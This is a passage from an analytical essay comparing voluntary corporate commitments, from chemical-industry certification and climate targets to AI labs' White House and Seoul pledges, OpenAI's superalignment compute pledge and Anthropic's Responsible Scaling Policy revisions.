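Critics had wanted this reform, but it seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members with other chemical plants before and after the change. They found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136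 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

These studies could have missed a small improvement, but certification might have achieved little for two reasons. An auditor who checks that a company has a system for managing pollution can pass a heavy polluter whose paperwork is in order. And because every member had to be certified, the certificate could not help outsiders tell keen members from reluctant ones.

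### Climate targets that nobody followed up

Companies have since made many promises about climate change. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that about 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. Announcing such a target costs a company almost nothing, and the deadline often falls after the chief executive has left.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined what happened when the deadlines arrived. They found 1,041 companies that had set themselves a target for 2020 covering most of their direct emissions or those from the energy they bought. Then they looked for any sign that somebody had noticed the outcome:

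| What happened to the target | Companies | Companies that issued a press release about the outcome | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 (8%) | 0 | 3 |
| Dropped without a reported outcome | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

Finnair's financial statements for 2020, for example, did not mention its climate target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

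Some companies that dropped a target had replaced it with a more ambitious one, and as a group they cut their emissions about as much as the companies that met theirs. But among the dropped targets whose outcome Jiang and colleagues could calculate from the company's own emissions figures, 63% would have been missed. The pandemic explains few of these cases, because only 15% of the companies stopped reporting in 2020.

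Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction to missed targets in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholders' proposals. Announcing a target, though, had improved both media coverage and ratings.

The three missed targets that reached the news all belonged to companies that had admitted the failure in their own reports. Shares in two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by 5.8% and 4.2% relative to expectations over roughly two weeks. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that audiences punish a broken promise when they hear about it. Unfortunately, the penalty then falls on companies that admit they missed a target.

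It may also have influenced other companies. Those that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records, and Jiang and colleagues suspect they had seen that missing a target had few consequences. If so, they copied the announcement without making the effort to meet the target.

Most companies reported meeting their promises, so none of this shows that the promises were worthless. But the companies supplied the figures themselves, and a firm that already expects its emissions to fall can safely promise that they will.

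### Green bonds and the price of a label

A company gives up more by issuing a green bond than by setting a target. It commits to spending the borrowed money on projects such as renewable energy or efficient buildings. It could have funded the same projects with an ordinary bond, so it gives up some freedom to get the label.

*Corporate green bonds* (Flammer, 2021) argues that this sacrifice makes the bond a credible signal. Many companies also pay an outside certifier to check the projects before the bond issue and the spending afterwards. Breaking the rules can be costly. In 2017 a dispute broke out over whether a €500 million bond from the Spanish oil company Repsol was really green. Repsol's shares fell about 1% that day, and the main green bond indexes later excluded the bond.

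Flammer collected 1,189 corporate green bonds from 2013 to 2018, about two thirds of them certified. When a listed company announced one, its shares rose an average of 0.49% more than expected from the wider market's movements. The rise was 0.71% for certified bonds and 0.27% for the rest, though that difference could be due to chance. The companies paid practically the same interest on green bonds as on similar ordinary ones, so cheaper borrowing does not explain the rise.

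To test whether the companies became greener, Flammer matched each of them with a similar company that had issued only ordinary bonds. From the second year after the issue, the green issuers' carbon emissions relative to their assets were down 12.9% compared with the matched companies. Certification seemed to matter here too. Over the whole period after issue, companies with certified bonds cut about 14 tons of carbon dioxide per $1 million of assets, while the 2-ton cut among the others was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between the two groups could still be due to chance.

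The bonds can't have caused most of the reduction, because the average bond was worth $260 million and the average issuer had assets of $33.5 billion. Flammer thinks the companies that issued them were already committed to cutting emissions. A bond can still signal that commitment, just as the diploma in Spence's model can identify productive workers without teaching them anything. Likewise, certifiers may not have changed any company's behaviour, since companies chose whether to accept an inspector and the committed ones were perhaps more willing. Responsible Care made certification compulsory, so outsiders couldn't judge a company's commitment by whether it chose to be certified.

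Other researchers are much less impressed by green bonds. Lam and Wurgler's *Green Bonds* (2024) found that only 2% of the money from American corporate and municipal green bonds was used to start projects with clearly new green features. About 30% of the corporate money refinanced ordinary debt, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Green bonds aren't driving new climate action in US, study says* (2024). Investors responded no better to bonds that paid for something new. A company that had built a wind farm purely for profit could therefore refinance it with a green bond and give up very little.

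Researchers also disagree about whether emissions fall. *The Carbon Footprint of Green Bonds* (2026) cites a 2024 study whose results agree with Flammer's and a 2025 study by Aswani and Rajgopal that found no evidence of a reduction. Green bonds are probably better evidence of a company's intentions than a bare target, but not by as much as one would conclude from Flammer's figures alone.

### Can a programme without penalties still help?

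Defenders reply that voluntary programmes have purposes besides impressing outsiders. Companies that meet to discuss safety can learn from one another and may develop practices that a regulator can later make compulsory. The evidence on such programmes is also more mixed than Responsible Care alone suggests. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that found some voluntary schemes quite effective at reducing pollution.

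Members may have learned from Responsible Care. The trade association ran numerous workshops on good practice, and accidents fell, as one would expect if members used what they learned. But a 1995 study of 16 facilities, which King and Lenox cite, found that the programme most influenced firms that already had some kind of environmental programme, so the firms that most needed the help apparently made less use of it.

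It is harder to argue that Responsible Care prepared the way for regulation. The association's original purpose, in the nineteenth century, was to protect its members from government rules that would harm them. Michael Givel, whose study Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite, used the association's formerly confidential documents and concluded that the programme was a publicity effort to avoid regulation.

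The defenders' best example comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in detail and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

INPO had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. It was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. After that, companies knew that ignoring INPO's inspectors could lead to a shutdown. The nuclear industry was also small, and regulation had removed much of the competition, so a company that spent money on safety had less reason to worry about losing customers to one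 that hadn't.

INPO's record is harder to test than that of Responsible Care because nearly every company in the industry joined at the same time, leaving almost no non-members to compare them with. Nuclear plants might also have become safer anyway after such a frightening accident. Even so, INPO is the clearest case here of an industry programme whose members had to take its inspectors seriously.

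### Inspection, and something to lose

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes can draw on outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation. They also tend to have impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum where members can revise the rules.

The chemical industry's experience after 2005 suggests that checks are of little use unless they measure what outsiders care about and someone can penalize a company for a bad result. INPO's inspectors looked at how safely a plant was running, and a regulator could shut the plant down, whereas a Responsible Care auditor could at most withhold a certificate.

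Penalties can also backfire if companies can hide their failures. Jiang and colleagues found that companies were more likely to drop their climate targets silently in countries with carbon pricing or mandatory environmental disclosure, possibly because an open failure would have been more embarrassing there. A promise therefore needs a fixed date on which the company, or preferably someone else, must publish the result.

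Companies that changed their conduct usually had a reason other than goodwill. Chemical firms wanted to avoid explosions at their own plants, and nuclear operators feared a shutdown. AI labs are as few as the nuclear operators were, but they compete much harder for customers, so a voluntary programme would need a larger penalty to have the same effect on them.

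## Two promises of July 2023: the White House commitments and OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Later that month, OpenAI and six other companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Neither promise required a sacrifice to make or set a penalty for breaking it. Both therefore depended on whether anyone could catch a company breaking its word and would then punish it.

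### Eight commitments and no penalty

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments. Eight more signed in September 2023, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House published the original commitments as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had done. The table sets their average score for each commitment beside a rough judgment of how easily an outsider could check it:

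| Commitment | Could outsiders check it? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using staff and outside experts | Partly: the text set no minimum amount of testing | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Hardly: most sharing is private | 53% |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models from theft | Hardly: companies keep security details secret | 17% |
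| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks | Yes | 92% |
| Publish reports on new models' abilities, limits and risks | Yes | 64% |
| Research harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | Hardly: the text set no amount or result | 55% |
| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | Hardly: almost any project would count | 35% |

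(Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Wang and colleagues also give 23% for weight security. The difference is Palantir, which gets no credit in their main text and full credit in their table of scores.)

Even the checkable commitments had gaps. The July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model already released. A company whose next model fell just short of GPT-4 could have skipped the tests without breaking its commitments. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

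The companies also gave up little by signing. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the companies would already be testing their models before release, and that the commitment did not specify what the testing would involve or who would do it.

The companies also risked little by breaking a commitment. The text included no penalties or arrangements for monitoring, and Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that it did not identify who would hold the companies accountable. Promises to "protect children" or "advance privacy" were so vague that a critic would have struggled to show that a company had broken them. The White House itself called the commitments a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them only until regulations covered the same issues.

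### Scoring what companies disclosed

Wang and colleagues turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and answered them for all 16 companies. Two team members independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

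The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies scored highest on watermarking, although Wang and colleagues gave full marks to the many that made no audio or image models. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. All 16 companies described what their models could do, as companies also do in advertisements. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

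A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Of the eight commitments, only the one to publish reports on new models required companies to tell the public what they had done, so a company that kept the others in private scored the same on them as one that did nothing. This matters most for weight security, because a company that explained its defences in full would weaken them. Private compliance is a poor excuse for the low score on rewarding people who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero, because a bounty attracts no reports if nobody has heard of it.

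Scores can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Wang and colleagues knew this but gave the point to keep the scoring consistent.

It is even harder to tell whether signing changed anything. The seven original signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Nobody has data on AI labs comparable to the emissions data King and Lenox used, and Wang and colleagues did not score companies that had refused to sign, or signatories before they signed.

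### Seoul: a promise with a deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations signed a second set of voluntary commitments with the British and South Korean governments. Besides the leading American labs, they included Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, now known as Z.ai. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the White House list almost item by item and adds more definite promises. Each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. It would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

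Companies still chose their own thresholds and could change their approach later if they explained why in public. But outsiders can check whether a framework exists on a given date, which makes this promise much easier to verify than most of the White House list.

The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that most of the signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. Four more companies had signed by December 2025, when *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing: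 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Some were still missing in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, almost 16 months after the deadline:

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
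| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |

Z.ai and Mistral signed but published nothing, and they received the same grades as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed. Nine companies are too few to prove much, but signing clearly did not guarantee that a company would follow through. Even the basic facts can be hard to settle, since in November the Future of Life Institute (2025) had listed Z.ai's framework as published.

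Seven reviewers assigned the grades, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of them, like the institute itself, are prominent advocates of action on catastrophic risk. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, which it could have done regardless of its views on open models.

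The existing frameworks have a lot of room for improvement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These standards are strict for such a young field, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so difficulty alone can't explain the low scores.

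Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. Some had also weakened their frameworks without clear justification, although the Seoul text required them to explain changes publicly. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, of which Anthropic's had been the best known.

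### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's other promise of July 2023 looked far more like a costly signal. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It said that such systems could lead to human extinction and that it did not yet know how to control them. A new team called Superalignment would do the work, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike.

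Labs compete for compute, meaning the use of specialised chips. A chip running a safety experiment can't also train or run a product, so visibly handing over a fifth of its chips to safety work would have been a sacrifice for OpenAI.

The wording allowed for much less than that. "Secured to date" tied the amount to what OpenAI had in July 2023, so its share of the company's total compute would shrink as OpenAI acquired more chips. The promise also didn't specify how the compute would be spread over the four years. A source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said even the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk at the end.

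Suppose that OpenAI's compute in July 2023 came to 100 units a year and that its total then doubled annually (both figures are invented). The team's share of everything OpenAI had would depend heavily on which reading it chose:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
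| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

On the last reading, nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. Within weeks, Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece critical of the company, described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's compute resources, without mentioning a cut-off date. That is more generous than any of the three readings, and if a critic understood the pledge that way, friendlier readers probably did too.

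Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, however they read it. They would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had in July 2023 and how much the team then received, and both figures were internal. The people who could see part of this information worked for OpenAI, and those who talked to Kahn did so anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company.

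### What the team received

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

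Most of these people said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work at the company, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Either way, the pledge depended on one executive's standing in the company, which made it an unreliable four-year promise.

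The team produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. In May 2024, less than one year into the planned four, Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike on social media. They thanked him and argued for rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building, with less emphasis on theories about future ones. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes don't address the 20%. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. This has some merit, since safety researchers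 who work alongside the people building models may have more influence than a separate team. But OpenAI could have moved the researchers and still published how much compute their work received.

According to Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that the team's share of compute had been about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI had disbanded the team, so it is hard to defend that share as on schedule, even on the most generous reading of the pledge, which would let most of the compute arrive in the final year.

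The pledge has the weakness Quek identified in installment costs, which is that the sender can stop paying them. OpenAI got the credit when it announced the pledge in July 2023, but the cost would have fallen over the next four years, where nobody outside the company could see it.

The two promises overlap on safety research. One of Wang and colleagues' 30 questions was whether a company advanced AI safety research, and OpenAI correctly got the point under their rules because it had published such research. OpenAI also had the best overall score for keeping the White House commitments, even though its staff said it had given its main safety team too little compute. The rules excluded press reports, so those claims did not count against it. OpenAI did miss the point for empowering its trust and safety teams.

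### A text to hold them to

Defenders of such pledges usually argue that other people can use a written promise. AI Lab Watch, which tracks labs' conduct, argues that a lab should announce its good plans as well as carry them out, because the announcement makes it more likely to follow through and encourages other labs to do the same. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, supporters of the White House commitments also valued their speed and the chance for lawmakers to see prototypes of possible rules in action.

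There is good evidence that journalists and watchdogs used the texts. On the first anniversary of the White House commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done to meet each commitment, and all but Inflection answered. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, wrote to Amazon in December 2024 to ask about its progress. Anthropic published a page that lists the steps it has taken on each of its voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend this page as a model for the other companies.

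The compute pledge was useful in the same way, despite its faults. Because OpenAI had named a figure, Kahn could report a broken promise, and the New Yorker could return to it almost two years later. If OpenAI had only pledged to invest heavily in safety, both would have had much less to report, and Leike's complaint might have passed for the usual complaint research teams make about their budgets.

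Exposure did not get the team its chips, though, because OpenAI had disbanded the team before Kahn's story appeared. A company can also satisfy a busy reporter by assessing itself, without having met its commitments. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information about risks by pointing to public documents, and Salesforce cited a bounty programme that did not clearly cover its AI systems.

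Lawmakers have made more use of the texts than anyone else. Stelling and colleagues describe how laws now incorporate the frameworks promised in Seoul. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Companies can therefore be fined for breaking commitments that began as voluntary, which is what Fearon meant by tying hands. The labs might have faced such laws anyway, but legislators would have found it harder to require frameworks if no company had written one. At the federal level, the labs were still signing voluntary commitments at the White House in September 2026.

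The California fine is small for companies of this size. In the invented example of a lab that would lose $500 million by delaying a model, the fine would be 0.2% of what the lab saved by breaking its commitment. It is also unclear what counts as a violation. Because the law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers have good reason to advise writing a weaker one.

The record up to mid-2026 is consistent with that advice. The Future of Life Institute found that five labs published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that four of the five had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Competition could explain the retreat just as well. To deal with competition, AI Lab Watch had suggested that where a step would be burdensome and ineffective for one lab alone, that lab should promise to take it if the others do,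 and explain how the others could assure it that they would. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each said they would support a pause if their rivals joined in, but none had defined what would trigger it or who would decide.

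## Anthropic's promise to pause, made in 2023 and dropped in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It dropped the promise in February 2026, without ever having had to pause. By then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others had published similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them.

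### Safeguards first, or a pause

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from any AI lab. In it, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet reliable enough to help anyone cause a catastrophe.

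A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Before training such a model further, Anthropic had to secure it well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal its weights. Anthropic could release the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

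Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to have the tests trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of real danger. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one round would then still be below the danger level at the next, because it would have grown only fourfold.

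If a test triggered before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had not been, training could resume only once the safeguards were in place. If the model was already past the danger level, Anthropic would lock its weights away and consider deleting them.

### How tightly the promise bound Anthropic

The promise tied Anthropic's hands in Fearon's sense, because Anthropic gave up nothing by making it but would be harmed by breaking it. Breaking it carried no legal penalty, so the harm would have come mainly from embarrassment and the reaction of Anthropic's own staff.

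Anthropic drew attention to its promise to pause, which made breaking it more embarrassing. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critical account of the policy's history, quotes an exchange in which someone complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the clause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told Mowshowitz's readers that Anthropic employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance.

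The policy also created some pressure inside the company. One employee had to report to the board every quarter on whether Anthropic was following it, and Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would have kept access to existing models during a pause, so Anthropic would have lost sales of new models but not all its revenue.

The policy's main weakness was that Anthropic could rewrite it. The board had to approve any change, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic had to publish the change before it took effect, but no outsider could veto it. Anthropic also designed the tests, judged the results, and left ASL-4 and above undefined. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe.

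Anthropic several times used its power to revise the policy. In October 2024, version 2.0 added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, but it dropped the sixfold margin and raised the maximum time between rounds of tests from three months to six. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had finished one round three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to provide the margin, though it thought the risk from these lapses was minimal.

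Version 2.0 also widened the emergency exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. In 2023 Anthropic had written that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped the promise to define each level before building models at the level below.

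### The safeguards that Anthropic did build

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model would not help novices make biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes what this involved. Researchers developed classifiers, separate models that block dangerous questions and answers. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and get other companies that sold access to Claude to run them too.

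Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without something like the RSP. He argues that a public goal with the leadership's support gave busy teams a reason to help with work that was not otherwise their priority. This explanation is plausible, though he is not a neutral witness, because he has worked on the policy full-time since January 2025.

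The record on security is less clear. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its list of past changes that the dangers at this level depended little on theft by the few employees capable of it. Karnofsky adds that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. A forum post published as news of the model broke, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of loosening its promises. The accusation had some merit, because the old standard might have required a delay that the new one did not.

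### Who copied the policy, and what they copied

Anthropic (2026) counts the spread of safety frameworks among the RSP's successes. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By early 2026 there were 11 besides Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund that the research institute GovAI published.

Anthropic's influence probably explains some of this. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP. Anthropic also points out that some rivals now run bioweapons classifiers similar to its own. This is better evidence than a document because classifiers cost money to build and annoy customers.

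But the labs also had other reasons to write frameworks. Karnofsky had worked with METR, then called ARC Evals, during 2023 to develop and pitch the idea, and in its first RSP Anthropic thanked the group for its advice. The British government was also promoting such policies. Karnofsky recalls that the prospects for strict regulation were then near their peak, so any lab had reason to show that it could regulate itself. Google DeepMind published its framework in the same month as the Seoul summit. Anthropic's example may well have shaped and hastened the early frameworks, but there is no sign that a rival changed its plans because it became convinced that Anthropic was sincere.

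Rivals copied the pause clause, at least on paper. In December 2025, METR listed conditions for halting model release and development among the elements that safety frameworks had in common. Stelling and colleagues found that the wording was often weaker, however. A lab that copied the clause also gave up nothing until one of its models crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice all require frameworks, but none of them includes the pause clause. Karnofsky thinks no government has come close to requiring a pause under particular conditions. He observes that policymakers are much more willing to require what labs already do. If he is right, the pause was the hardest part of the RSP to turn into law because no lab had ever carried one out.

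### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the old promises moved to the second list:

| Subject | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
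| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still promised, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting weights from hackers working for states | Expected of Anthropic at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | A written case that the risks were acceptable, once a model could replace a junior researcher | A higher threshold, with security and monitoring projects but no such case required |
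| Plans for new safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public "roadmap" of specific goals that are not binding |
| Public reporting | Reports tied to particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report on all public models, and some internal ones, every three to six months |

Williams and Freund also noticed that references to cyberattacks and to radiological and nuclear weapons had disappeared without explanation.

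In a Risk Report, Anthropic must assess the overall danger and explain why it believes the benefits justify that danger. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Anthropic can therefore release a model it considers very dangerous as long as it admits the danger.

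Outside review is required only if a report both covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and withholds information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic must then show a nearly complete version to a reviewer with no financial interest in the company, who publishes an assessment. No model required this in February 2026, but METR reviewed the part of the first Risk Report on automated AI research.

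The roadmap is easier to check than the old standards, though some of its goals were modest. Anthropic announced in April that it had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

An appendix sets out what remains of the promise to hold back:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can strongly argue that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
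- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match their level of safety, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for. Anthropic itself also judges the evidence. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a way to signal intentions, and he doubts that it will do much good or harm.

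Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, without restoring the pause:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research, and stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and guaranteed it regular briefings |
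| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and refined the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the automated-research threshold again, required Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted something, and limited the guarantee of access to unredacted reports to at least 200 employees |

Version 3.2 gave a body outside management more power to check the company. Version 3.4 partly weakened oversight, because fewer employees can now compare the public reports with the full versions. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to see the full reports. Anthropic explained that the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

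### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone may make the world less safe, because careless developers would set the pace of AI development and the lab that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic also found that its thresholds did not produce clear warnings. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But even a large laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. A pause based on such evidence would have been hard to justify to governments, which had become less interested in safety. Some of the safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

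Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought the old rules would have required a pause of perhaps several years, and that Anthropic's models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. That prospect put "enormous" pressure on staff to find that a model fell short of a threshold. He does not think their judgments were unreasonable, but he disliked the incentive. Companies face a similar temptation to drop climate targets quietly.

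Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky expected that in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would make Anthropic look deluded while rivals found it easier to raise money and hire. Both predictions could be right, since observers may think a lab is sincere but mistaken. Neither had been tested when Anthropic dropped the promise, months before the training delays of autumn 2026.

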